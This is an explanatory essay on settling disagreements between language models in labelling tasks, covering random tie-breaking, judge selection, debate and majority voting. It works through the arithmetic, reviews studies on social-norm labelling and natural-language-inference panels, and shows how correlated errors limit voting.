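# Ensembles and Debate as Ways to Resolve Disagreement Between Language Models in Labelling Tasks

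## What can be done when two models give different labels

A labelling task assigns each item one or more categories from a fixed list. The items may be survey answers, web pages, court rulings or abstracts of scientific papers, and the list may be as short as "relevant" and "irrelevant". Social scientists call this work coding or annotation, and have long had two or more trained people label the same items separately, compare results and settle the differences. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of this work, and researchers have kept the practice of having items labelled more than once. For example, *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) had two models, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, label 800 claims from peer reviews of machine-learning papers as supported, partially supported, not supported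 or not determined. A person had to break the tie on about four claims in ten.

Having a person settle disagreements is expensive. Without one, a designer can pick one of the two labels at random, count votes, ask another model to choose, or let the models exchange reasons and revise their labels. For two models, simple arithmetic shows that picking at random can't improve on the better model alone, and that the other methods must resolve disagreements more accurately than most people expect in order to do so.

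People ask two different models, rather than the same model twice, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Models from different developers or families are called heterogeneous, unlike copies of one model or repeated answers sampled from it. Even models of similar size can differ widely. *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models, all old by now (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B), on finding topics such as fear of weight gain in texts about eating disorders. Some missed many relevant passages but were usually right about the ones they flagged, while others caught more but raised more false alarms. The degree to which models are wrong on the same items is their error correlation, and the higher it is, the less a second model helps.

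### One abstract, four ways to settle it

Screening papers for a systematic review is a labelling task in which the screener checks each title and abstract against the review's written criteria and marks the paper "include" or "exclude". Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, found that models generally agree on these decisions but still disagree on some. Mean agreement was 0.830 on Gwet's AC1, a measure that corrects for chance and reaches 1 at perfect agreement.

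Suppose a review of test-writing software includes only experiments on professional developers. One abstract describes an experiment on forty master's students, most of whom work part-time as programmers. Model A labels it "include" on the grounds that the participants write software for pay, while Model B labels it "exclude" on the grounds that the study recruited them as students. The review's protocol classifies participants by how the study recruited them, so "exclude" is correct.

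Random tie-breaking chooses one of the conflicting labels by chance, regardless of the abstract's content. It labels this abstract correctly half the time.

An ensemble combines labels that models gave independently, and the most familiar kind is voting. When two models disagree, the vote is tied, so a coin toss or a third voter has to settle it.

In judge selection, a third model chooses between the conflicting labels. Model C receives the abstract, the criteria and usually the reasons that A and B gave, and returns one of the two labels. If C labels the abstract without seeing A's and B's output, judge selection on a two-category task is the same as a three-way vote. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used three models in this way to give pass-or-fail verdicts on individual assertions. Whenever two models disagreed, the third decided the verdict, and the three differed systematically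 in strictness: Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of the assertions, GPT-5.4 Thinking 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.7%. A strict third model will tend to break ties with a fail, regardless of the assertion's merits.

In a debate, the models see each other's labels and reasons and may revise their own labels or argue before a judge. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) uses a form in which two models each give a first label, comment on the other's, and then give a final label after reading both comments. A judge model decides only if the final labels still differ. On the disputed abstract, B's comment might quote the recruitment rule and lead A to change its label to "exclude". But A's comment about paid work might just as easily lead B to drop a correct label, leaving both models with the wrong one.

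Each method takes more computation than a single label from a single model, so it should be compared with the most accurate model in the system labelling alone, counting the judge if there is one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) shows that the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. The study gave 150 competition mathematics questions to an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and took the majority vote over 16 of its answers. A stronger open model, gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3-30B, overrode that vote whenever enough of its own eight answers agreed on something else. The overrides raised the weaker model's accuracy at some settings, but a plain vote over the stronger model's eight answers alone scored higher at every setting. A related safeguard is to give each method the same number of model calls or tokens.

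### The four groups of items

If two models label the same items and we check their labels against the correct ones, each item falls into one of four groups. The shares in the last column are an invented example.

| Group | Stronger model | Weaker model | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | right | right | 60% |
| b | right | wrong | 20% |
| c | wrong | right | 10% |
| d | wrong | wrong | 10% |

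The stronger model scores a + b, or 80%, and the weaker one a + c, or 70%. In *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, Ali (2026) builds a theory of model pairs on this split, calling c, where a second model can help, the rescue set, and b, where it can only do harm, the damage set. The damage set is always larger than the rescue set by the accuracy gap, b − c.

All of this assumes that each item has one correct label, which is not always true. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that 13 models disagreed with one another much more on texts that human coders also disagreed about.

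Random tie-breaking gets every item in a right, because both labels are correct, and on average it gets half of those in b and c right and none of those in d. Its expected accuracy is therefore a + (b + c)/2. This equals the average of the two models' accuracies, ((a + b) + (a + c))/2, so random tie-breaking cannot beat the stronger model on average. It falls short by (b − c)/2, half the accuracy gap, and matches the stronger model only when the two are equally accurate. In the example it scores 75%, five points below the stronger model.

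*Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) gives the general form of this result. Breaking a tie at random has an expected score equal to the mean score of the tied answers, so another rule can do better only by picking better-than-average answers. On a small test set, the actual score can differ from the expected one by chance. With 100 items in the example's proportions, coin flips beat the stronger model only if they pick the correct label on more than 20 of the 30 split items, which happens about one time in fifty.

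A vote between two models is no better than a coin flip unless the votes carry more information than one label each. To get that information, Ali's experiment had ten open models of 20 to 31 billion parameters answer 3,000 multiple-choice questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark, 24 times each, and pooled the answers for each of the 45 possible pairs. A model that gives the same answer every time then outweighs one whose answers vary. With equal weights, the pooled vote gained 47% of the items that only the weaker model had right and lost 28% of those that only the stronger model had right, whereas a coin flip would gain and lose 50%. The average pair still scored 0.77 points below its stronger member, because there were more items that only the stronger model had right. At the same rates, the pair in the example would gain 4.7 points, lose 5.6 and finish at about 79%. Closely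 matched pairs did better. For example, Gemma-4-31B alone scored 69.0%, and pooling its answers with those of Qwen3.6-27B raised the score to 70.8%.

### What a judge has to achieve

Let j be the share of items in b and c combined on which the judge picks the correct label. The system scores a + j(b + c), which exceeds the stronger model's score, a + b, only if j is greater than b/(b + c).

In the example the threshold is 20/30, or 66.7%. A judge that picks correctly on 60% of these items is well above chance, but the system scores 78%, two points worse than the stronger model alone. A rule that always takes the stronger model's label, without reading anything, is right on exactly b/(b + c) of these items, so the judge must beat that share to improve on the stronger model. The threshold rises as the models grow further apart in accuracy, and with b at 25% and c at 5% it is 83.3%.

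A capable judge also raises the accuracy the system must reach to be worthwhile. Suppose the judge in the original example would score 85% if it labelled every item itself. The system must then beat 85%, and since a contributes 60 points, the judge has to choose correctly on more than 25 of the remaining 30. Reporting only that the system beat models A and B leaves out the comparison with the judge alone, which shows whether A and B were needed.

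*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) proved a version of the threshold for a selector that chooses among any number of models. Even a low rate of harm can outweigh a selector's gains. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026), a model chose among five answers from Qwen3.6-35B to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. It corrected 5 of the 18 wrong first answers that could have been corrected, but replaced 15 of the 283 correct first answers with wrong ones. The harm rate was only about 5%, but it applied to a group many times larger than the one that could benefit.

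The best possible judge has j = 1 and scores a + b + c. This is the oracle accuracy, the share of items on which at least one model is right, and it is 90% in the example. Chen (2026) states in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, for a pool of any size, no rule that outputs one of the models' answers can have an accuracy above 1 minus the rate at which all the models are wrong on the same item. This limit applies to votes and also to routers, which are programs that choose a model for each question before any model has answered.

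Oracle accuracy, the share of questions that at least one model gets right, can overstate how much a judge could gain by choosing among the models' answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on four-option legal questions. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. But 15 programs guessing at random would include the right answer on 98.7% of questions, so the oracle figure is poor evidence that the models have different knowledge. Cakiroglu and colleagues found a related effect when they trained one small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, five times and compared the resulting versions on geometry problems. The oracle scored 11.3 points higher than the best single version on their measure of reliability, but randomly reshuffling the right and wrong answers among the versions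 reproduced 9.6 of those points.

Even a real gap between the best single model and the oracle may be impossible to close. On a mix of standard benchmarks, the best of Chen's 15 current models scored 92.3% and the oracle 96.7%, but none of the four routers Chen tried improved measurably on the best model. One router, GPT-5-mini with a summary of every model's strengths, sent every question to the strongest model. A judge has more information than a router, since it sees the competing labels and often the reasons for them, but it still needs some sign of which model is right on each item.

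### Three or more categories

When there are only two categories, two models that both mislabel an item must give it the same label. The models therefore agree on every item in d, and nothing marks those items as doubtful. The disagreement set, the items on which the models' independent labels differ, consists of exactly b and c.

With more than two categories, both models can be wrong and still disagree. Group d then splits into items on which the models share a wrong label and items on which they give different wrong labels, called d₂. The disagreement set becomes b + c + d₂, and choosing between the two labels can't give the right answer on the d₂ items. The formulas for random tie-breaking and oracle accuracy don't change, nor does the judge's threshold on items where exactly one model is right. However, the judge's accuracy measured on all conflicts does change. If d₂ is 4% in the example,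 the models conflict on 34% of items. The judge must be right on more than 20/34 of those, or 58.8%, and can be right on at most 30/34, or 88.2%.

In the *Peerify* labels, which come from a real four-category task, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes disagreed. One model was right in about 49% of these conflicts, the other in about 41%, and neither in about 10%. If a judge model had replaced the human arbiter, it would have had to pick the right label in more than 54% of the conflicts where one model was right, just to match the better model.

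How much of d appears as disagreement depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated. If two models both answered a four-option question wrong and their errors were random, they would choose the same wrong option a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement among wrong answers across many pairs of models, with a rate of 97% for two closely related Llama models. Manrique and colleagues found a rate of 87% among the newer models they tested. When both models in pairs like these are wrong, they therefore usually give the same label, and the error looks like consensus.

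Some designs let the judge write a new label. *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (2026) compared voting with a model adjudicator for marking opinions in text, where each label has several parts. Voting over whole labels could only return a label that an annotator had proposed. The adjudicator reread the text, and on the more complex of two tasks, 33% of its output contained an element that no annotator had suggested. Such a judge can repair items in d₂, but it can also reject both labels when one was right. It is then close to being a third labeller, so the baseline for the design is the judge's accuracy when it labels alone.

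### What debate can repair and what it can spoil

Choosing between the two models' labels can't affect whether the final label is correct when both models are right (a) or both are wrong (d). Debate can, because a model that reads a new argument may switch to a label that neither model started with. It may therefore correct an error both models made or introduce one where both were right.

Its effect can be written as gains minus losses. Let g be the share of a group that starts wrong in the stronger model's hands and ends right, and let l be the share of a group that starts right and ends wrong. Then

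change in accuracy = c·g(c) + d·g(d) − a·l(a) − b·l(b),

measured against the stronger model alone. Random tie-breaking is the special case in which g(c) and l(b) are one half and the other two rates are zero. Ali derives an identity with the same four terms for pooled votes, and in that setting the contributions of a and d were tiny, below 0.12 points on average on every dataset.

Debate can also correct items in d and spoil items in a. Suppose that in the running example it corrects 60% of c and 10% of d, gaining 6 + 1 = 7 points, and spoils 25% of b and 2% of a, losing 5 + 1.2 = 6.2 points. The system's accuracy is then 80.8%, slightly above the stronger model's. If spoilage in a rises from 2% to 5%, the loss grows to 5 + 3 = 8 points and accuracy drops to 79%. Because a is six times the size of d here, debate must correct 6% of d to offset spoiling 1% of a.

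Debate can correct an answer that every model initially got wrong. *MAD-Fact* (2025), which used debate to check factual claims, describes a case in which three debaters began with the wrong answer and reached a wrong consensus before arriving at the correct one. Ki and colleagues found that such reversals were rare in their debates, as were cases in which two correct models both moved to a wrong label. Debate can also introduce more errors than it corrects. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, *HCP-MAD* (2026) found that a standard form of debate changed 14.85% of all answers from right to wrong and only 6.11% from wrong to right. The paper's own, more selective design changed 1.13% from right to wrong and 6.38% from wrong to right.

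A final accuracy figure hides how many answers a debate corrected and how many it spoiled. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) gives an example in which three copies of GLM-4.6 debated 200 questions. The majority was right on 152 questions before the debate and 151 after it, because debate corrected 5 wrong majorities and overturned 6 right ones. Over 6,925 debates with various models, debate corrected 804 wrong majorities and overturned 251 right ones, though it helped some models and harmed others. Each panel held copies of a single model and was compared with its own first vote, so these results do not show that debate between different models beats the strongest of them.

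Designers often hold a debate only when the first labels differ. This saves money and keeps the correct labels in a from being changed, but it also means that debate can't correct the shared wrong labels in d. On a two-category task, no items in d are debated, and a debate can only end on one of the two labels already given. Debate then has the same ceiling as a judge, a + b + c, and the same threshold, b/(b + c).

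### Why scores average and labels do not

Averaging two models' labels can reduce error when the labels are numbers. Suppose two models rate how well an abstract fits a review, and the right rating is 60 out of 100. If one model gives 70 and the other 45, their average of 57.5 is closer to the truth than either rating, because one was too high and the other too low. If the models' errors are uncorrelated and have no systematic bias, with variances s² for the better model and t² for the worse, the average has an error variance of (s² + t²)/4. This is smaller than s² whenever t² is less than 3s², so a second model can improve the result even if it is clearly worse than the first.

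Opposing errors in labels can't be averaged out, because there is no category halfway between "include" and "exclude". The combined label has to be one or the other, and when two models disagree, neither label has a majority. Qiu and colleagues worked around this by having each of four models return the phrases that supported its label. They scored how closely those phrases matched the description of the topic, combined the scores across the models, and used the result to remove false positives from the pooled labels. The scores agreed more across models than the yes-or-no labels did.

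Averaging the two models' scores can also break the tie over the master's students. If model A gives the abstract 0.55 for inclusion and model B gives it 0.10, the average is 0.325, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the abstract is correctly excluded. This works only if a model gives lower scores when it is likely to be wrong. If A had given 0.95 for the same mistaken reason, the average would have been 0.525 and the abstract would have been included.

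## Social-norm labels: debate tried on 21 pairs of models

Ki and colleagues had seven small open models debate, in all 21 possible pairs, whether someone's behaviour in a short story was socially acceptable. Debate was nearly always more accurate than either debater, but in 19 of the 21 pairs it was less accurate than the larger judge model labelling the stories by itself. The paper includes enough figures for us to apply the arithmetic of the four groups to these models.

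### The stories and the three labels

The stories come from NormAd-ETI, a set of about 2,600 short English descriptions of etiquette situations in 75 countries. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) built it for *NormAd* by taking norms from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian reference work on customs, and having GPT-4 write a story and a one-sentence rule for each. In a story for Egypt, a dinner guest eagerly finishes everything on his plate, but the rule is to leave a little food as a sign of abundance. The correct label is "No" because he broke the rule. "Yes" means that the action follows the rule, and "Neither" means that it neither follows nor breaks it. For the "Neither" stories, Rao and colleagues used norms from a different cultural region so that the rule would be irrelevant to the story.

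The three labels are about equally common, and a model that always answered "Yes" would score only 36%. Two graduate students who saw the rules matched the official labels on 95.6% of a sample of 480 stories, so the labels are mostly sound. Crowd workers who checked 300 stories approved the rules, the labels and the links between them 84.2% of the time on average.

In the debates, Ki and colleagues always gave the models the country and the rule, so the task was mostly careful reading. A model doesn't have to know Egyptian table manners to see that an empty plate breaks a rule about leaving food. The seven models scored between 42.8% and 51.0% without the rule and between 63.5% and 70.7% with it.

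### How a pair reached its label

The debaters were Llama-3, Gemma-2, EXAONE-3, Yi-1.5, InternLM-2.5, Aya-23 and SeaLLM-3, all from 2024 and with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Ki and colleagues chose models with different language coverage, hoping they would know different things. For example, EXAONE-3 specialises in Korean and English, and Aya-23 covers 23 languages.

Each model gave a first label with a short explanation, exchanged comments once with its partner, and then gave a final label. The models were instructed to keep their comments to less than three sentences. If the final labels still differed, Gemma-2-27B, about three times the size of the debaters, decided the label based on the whole exchange.

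Ki and colleagues instructed the judge to make no "independent judgments" and to rely solely on the debate. Yet they had chosen it largely because its own judgments on these same stories were the most accurate of the four candidates'. It scored 79.2%, compared with 78.9% for Yi-1.5-34B, 74.1% for Llama-3-70B and 67.8% for ChatGPT.

### From first labels to final ruling

Across the 21 pairs, the two models averaged 66.4% and 67.5% alone, and their oracle accuracy averaged 81.9%. Debate with the judge averaged 76.3%, nearly eight points above the 68.6% average for the better model in each pair. Debate scored lower than the better model in only one pair, Yi-1.5 and Aya-23, where it reached 69.9% compared with 70.7% for Yi-1.5 alone.

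After debate, two pairs scored above their oracle, the share of stories that at least one of the two models labelled correctly alone. Llama-3 and Aya-23 reached 77.0% against an oracle of 72.9%, and InternLM-2.5 and Aya-23 reached 74.1% against 70.8%. The debates must have corrected some labels that both models got wrong alone, since choosing between their original labels could not have produced these scores.

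The paper also gives counts for each stage of the debate. Added up over all pairs, they come to the following shares of stories.

| Stage | Both models right | Models split | Both models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labels | 29.5% | 56.0% | 14.5% |
| After the exchange | 63.7% | 18.8% | 17.5% |

The models resolved most of their disagreements during the debate, usually by settling on the right label, but the share of stories that both models got wrong also rose by three percentage points. The judge's rulings then brought the share of correct final labels to 76.3%.

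The rise from 29.5% to 63.7% in the share of stories both models got right probably overstates the effect of the exchange, because the starting figure is surprisingly low. The models' scores when working alone imply that both were right on 52.0% of stories (66.4 + 67.5 − 81.9). Measured from that figure, the exchange added about 12 points instead of 34. The opening prompt in a debate also asks for an explanation, which may have made the first labels worse, but the paper doesn't discuss the gap.

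The paper's sample debates show how labels changed in both directions. In one story for Taiwan, a guest stays seated at dinner while her friend's parents eat standing up. The rule given with the story is about punctuality, so the correct label is "Neither", but Llama-3 and Yi-1.5 both began with "No". Llama-3 justified this with a supposed Taiwanese custom of standing to eat. Yi-1.5 explained that the rule was irrelevant to the story, which should have led it to "Neither". Llama-3 agreed with that point in its comment, and both models switched to the correct label.

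In a story for India, by contrast, debate replaced correct labels with wrong ones. A guest turns down a cup of tea, and the rule is to accept what a host offers. Llama-3 and SeaLLM-3 both correctly answered "No" at first. SeaLLM-3 then commented that the refusal could be a matter of personal preference, after which Llama-3 changed its label to "Yes" and SeaLLM-3 changed its label to "Neither".

### Llama-3 and Gemma-2

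Llama-3 alone scored 63.7%, Gemma-2 alone scored 68.9%, and their oracle, the share of stories that at least one of them got right, was 82.6%. Adding the two models' scores double-counts the stories both got right, so subtracting the oracle gives the share both got right, 50.0% (63.7 + 68.9 − 82.6).

| Group | Share of stories |
|---|---|
| Both right | 50.0% |
| Only Gemma-2 right | 18.9% |
| Only Llama-3 right | 13.7% |
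| Both wrong | 17.4% |

Random tie-breaking would score 66.3%, 2.6 points worse than using Gemma-2 alone. A judge choosing between the two labels would have to be right on more than 58% of the stories where exactly one model was right (18.9 out of 32.6 percentage points) to improve on Gemma-2.

Debate with the judge scored 79.7%, a large improvement on both debaters. The score was almost 11 points above Gemma-2 and equal to the best result of any pair. A judge choosing between the original labels would have had to pick correctly 91% of the time to match it.

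### The judge working alone

Gemma-2-27B, the judge in these debates, scored 79.2% alone. Only two pairs beat that, Llama-3 with Gemma-2 and Gemma-2 with Aya-23. Both scored 79.7%, a lead of half a point, or about 13 stories. When Gemma-2-27B reviewed its own answer before choosing a label, it scored 80.1%, higher than any of the 21 debates. On average, debate with the judge scored 2.9 points lower than the judge alone.

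Debate was also slower. The exchange took an average of 3 hours 12 minutes for the full set of stories, and the judge's rulings took another 28 minutes. Gemma-2-27B labelled every story by itself in 1 hour 52 minutes.

The system did worse than the judge it contained mainly because the judge received so few of the stories. The debaters agreed on about 81% of them, and their shared label stood even when it was wrong. In an appendix, Ki and colleagues tested two other ways of settling the disagreements that remained after the exchange. One picked one of the final labels at random, and the other used the answer key to pick the right label whenever either model had given it. The table compares these results with the corresponding figures for the models' original labels. The random score in the first row is the average of the models' accuracies.

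| Labels to choose from | Random choice | Choice by Gemma-2-27B | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no debate | 66.9% | not tested | 81.9% |
| Final labels, after the exchange | 71.8% | 76.3% | 79.8% |

The judge closed more than half of the gap between random choice and the oracle, which means it picked correctly on about 78% of the stories where only one debater was right. Most of the remaining errors were on stories where both debaters were wrong. Even perfect picks would therefore have raised the average only to 79.8%, barely above the 79.2% that Gemma-2-27B scored alone, and would have left six of the pairs below that score.

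Debate gave slightly more even accuracy across cultures, one of the study's main aims. Ki and colleagues divided the accuracy for each cultural region by the accuracy for English-speaking countries, so a ratio of 1 means equal accuracy. The average was 0.972 for debate, 0.969 for self-reflection by the small models and 0.964 for Gemma-2-27B alone. The differences are small, and the ratio can also rise because accuracy for English-speaking countries falls.

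*Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) has the same problem of a strong judge. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, debates between copies of the small model Phi-4 scored highest, at 67.2%, when a strong model judged them, and the paper attributes this to the judge's strength. We can learn little about debate from this result without knowing what the judge scores alone.

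The evidence for debate is stronger when the judge is weaker than the debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose an answer to a coding or logic problem, a second copy criticise it and a weaker model decide whether the answer was correct. Adding the critic helped the judge in three of five model pairings, compared with using the proposer alone. The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones in those three pairings and about equally good in the other two, where the criticism made no measurable difference. Ki and colleagues' judge was better at the task than any of the debaters, so it had less to gain from their arguments.

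### What the exchange did for the debaters

Ki and colleagues acknowledge that only two pairs matched the judge, but they argue that debate mainly improves the debaters themselves, so its benefit doesn't come only from using a larger model. They report that in 19 of the 21 pairs, both debaters became more accurate than they had been alone. The published scores show 18 such pairs, plus two in which one model improved and the other stayed level. In the remaining pair, Yi-1.5 fell from 70.7% to 54.8% after debating Aya-23.

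The reply is largely right. The debaters' own final labels, before any ruling, averaged 71.7%, up from 66.9% when the models worked alone. Some of that gain could have come from a second look at the story, without another model's help. Ki and colleagues tested this with self-reflection, in which a model answers, comments on its own answer and then answers again. This takes three calls, as many as each debater makes. Self-reflection raised the average to 68.9%, so it accounts for about two of the nearly five points. The other model seems to have contributed the remaining three.

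Debate helped some models much more than others. Averaged over their six partners, SeaLLM-3 and Aya-23 each gained about eight points, while EXAONE-3 and Yi-1.5 gained less than two. EXAONE-3 was the least accurate model alone, at 63.5%, yet five of the other six models scored highest after debating it. It may have been a useful partner because it made different mistakes from the others. Four of its pairs had the highest oracle scores in the study, from 87.5% to 91.6%, while no pair without it exceeded 83.9%.

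SeaLLM-3 improved most when debating EXAONE-3, going from 68.1% alone to 79.5%. After reading comments from a weaker model, this 7-billion-parameter model slightly outscored Gemma-2-27B. The judge's rulings then lowered the pair's score to 77.6%. The 79.5% is the best of 42 debater scores, so luck may have contributed, but it's the strongest evidence in the study for the authors' reply. It also suggests that someone with only small models could do well to keep the exchange, skip the judge and use the better debater's final label. On average that label was right 75.5% of the time, against 76.3% with the judge, though a user would need some labelled examples to find out which debater was better.

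Repeated self-reflection is a stronger baseline, which Ki and colleagues tested with Llama-3 and Gemma-2. Two rounds of self-reflection took about as long as a debate and brought Llama-3 to 67.8%, compared with 66.5% when it debated Gemma-2. Gemma-2 reached 76.7% in the debate but only 74.6% even after three rounds of self-reflection. Extending the debate to as many as five rounds did not improve on the pair's 79.7%, and Llama-3 sometimes got stuck repeating itself. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that a single critique gave nearly all of the benefit and that rebuttals added no measurable improvement.

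In a second version of the debate, each model could choose between reflecting on its own answer and commenting on the other's. The average with the judge was slightly lower, at 75.6%. InternLM-2.5 did very badly, scoring 28.3% when paired with Gemma-2. Gemma-2 and EXAONE-3 reached 80.4%, the only result in either version above the judge's self-reflection score of 80.1%.

### The comparison that is missing

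The empty cell in the table above is the most important gap in the study. Ki and colleagues never had Gemma-2-27B choose between the debaters' first labels without a debate, so we can't tell how much of the 76.3% a good judge could have achieved alone.

When the models worked alone, both were right on an average of 52.0% of stories and exactly one was right on another 29.9%. If the judge had picked correctly on 78% of those, as it did after the exchange, the system would have scored about 75%, a point below debate. This rough estimate could be too low, because the disagreements that survive an exchange may be the hardest ones, or too high, because the judge would have had no comments to read.

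Even this simpler system would probably have scored lower than its judge, Gemma-2-27B, which scored 79.2% alone. To match that, the judge would have needed to pick correctly about 91% of the time.

A fair test would give the judge the first labels and explanations from the same runs that began the debates. It would also record the judge's own label for each disputed story, to show whether forbidding the judge to use its own judgment made the system less accurate.

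### A label that the prompt did not define

Debate helped most on the "Neither" stories, possibly because the prompt offered "Neither" as an answer without saying what it meant. A model could reasonably interpret it to mean that the behaviour was borderline, when it meant that the rule didn't apply. In the Taiwan story, Yi-1.5 identified the rule as irrelevant but still gave the wrong label.

Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, tested the effect of defining the labels, using seven mostly newer models and a corrected version of the stories. Given the rule and the benchmark's original question, the models recognised an average of 47% of the "Neither" stories. Adding a clause that defined all three labels raised this to 73%, while accuracy on the "Yes" and "No" stories stayed about the same (92% before, 93% after). These figures imply that overall accuracy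 rose from 78% to about 87%, a gain at least as large as debate's gain over the better debater in Ki and colleagues' study. A clause that defined only "Neither" raised recognition of those stories further, to 80%, but lowered accuracy on the "Yes" and "No" stories by 13 points.

The two studies used different models and stories, so their gains aren't directly comparable. Still, some of the gain from debate may have come from the models working out what the third label meant, which could have been explained in a clearer prompt with almost no extra computation.

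Single models have also improved a lot since then. Singh and colleagues asked newer models the original question without debate. An 8-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, about the size of Ki and colleagues' debaters, scored 80.2%. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 89.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 92.8%, within three points of the graduate students.

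## Inference labels: nine models voting with shared errors

Voting is simpler than debate because the models never see each other's answers, and adding a third voter breaks most ties between two. But a vote can be less accurate than the best model in it, because weaker models can outvote a better one and models from different developers often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated that nine models from seven developers carried about as much information as two independent voters.

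### How two weaker voters overrule a better one

The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for voting in 1785. If voters choose between two options independently, and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more accurate as more voters join, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three voters and 90.1% with nine.

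Those figures are for equally accurate voters. Suppose instead that one model is right on 90% of items and two others are each right on 70%, still with independent errors and two categories.

| Which models are right | Share of items | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 44.1% | right |
| The strong model and one weaker model | 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 37.8% | right |
| Only the two weaker models | 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 4.9% | right |
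| Only the strong model | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 8.1% | wrong |
| One weaker model, or none | 0.1 × (1 − 0.49) = 5.1% | wrong |

The majority vote is right on 86.8% of items, 3.2 percentage points below the strong model alone. The two weaker models correct the strong model on 4.9% of items but wrongly overrule it on 8.1%. With four such weaker models, the vote is right on 89.0% of items. With six, it reaches 91.1% and exceeds the strong model's 90%.

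A better rule gives each model a weight. If errors are independent, the two categories are equally common and each model errs equally often in both directions, the best weight for a model with accuracy p is its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the strong model answers "relevant" and the other two answer "irrelevant". This pattern has probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081 if the item is relevant and 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049 if it isn't, so the strong model is right in 62% of such cases. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums of weights. The strong model's weight is ln 9 = 2.20 and each weaker model's is ln(7/3) = 0.85. The two weaker models together have a weight of only 1.70, so the best rule is always to follow the strong model. They could overrule it only if each were right more than 75% of the time, because each would then have odds above 3 to 1, and their combined odds would exceed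 the strong model's 9 to 1.

Real models are often this unequal. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 current models and compared each group's vote with its best member. On average, the vote scored about two points below the best member on a mix of easy benchmarks and ten points below on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test.

### Nine models against a hundred people

Kohli's main task was natural language inference, in which a labeller reads two sentences and decides how the second relates to the first. Given "Two women are walking a dog in the park", "The women are outdoors" is an entailment, because it must be true. "The women are asleep" is a contradiction, and "The women are sisters" is neutral, because it could be true or false.

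The items came from ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 people labelled every item, and Kohli took the most common human label as correct. He drew 1,000 items from each of three datasets, split equally between low, medium and high human disagreement. This made the samples harder than ordinary test sets. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, use the three labels above. In the third, AlphaNLI, the labeller picks which of two explanations fits a story better. Kohli also ran the panel on RewardBench, where the labeller picks the better of two chatbot answers.

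The nine models date from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Their accuracies on MNLI ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%, much closer together than those of the three voters in the example above.

| Dataset | Vote of nine | Best single model | Predicted vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
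| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The vote scored lower than the best model on three datasets and 0.2 points higher on MNLI. Kohli picked the best model using the answer key, which slightly inflates its score, but that can't explain the 6.5-point gap on SNLI.

To get the predictions in the last column, Kohli measured how often each model gave each label to items with a given correct label. He then simulated nine models with the same error rates but independent errors. The simulated panel did far better than the real one on every dataset, so the models' individual accuracies can't be the main reason that voting gained so little.

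### Where 2.18 effective votes comes from

Shared errors can be measured by scoring each model 1 on every item it gets wrong and 0 on every item it gets right, then computing the correlation between two models' scores. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models miss exactly the same items. Across the 36 pairs of the nine models, the mean correlation on MNLI was 0.391. The lowest was 0.161, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, and the highest was 0.603, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

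A formula from survey statistics converts this mean into a number of independent votes. Suppose there are k models, each model's list has variance s² and each pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the lists is then ks² + k(k − 1)ρs², the second term coming from the pairs. Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average:

s² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

An average of n independent lists would have variance s²/n. The two are equal when

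n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Nine models with an error correlation of 0.391 give 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. Panels of five drawn from the nine already average 1.96. Adding models can't raise the figure above 1/ρ, about 2.6 here, unless their errors are less correlated than those of the present nine. Halving the correlation to about 0.2 would raise the nine models' figure to 3.5.

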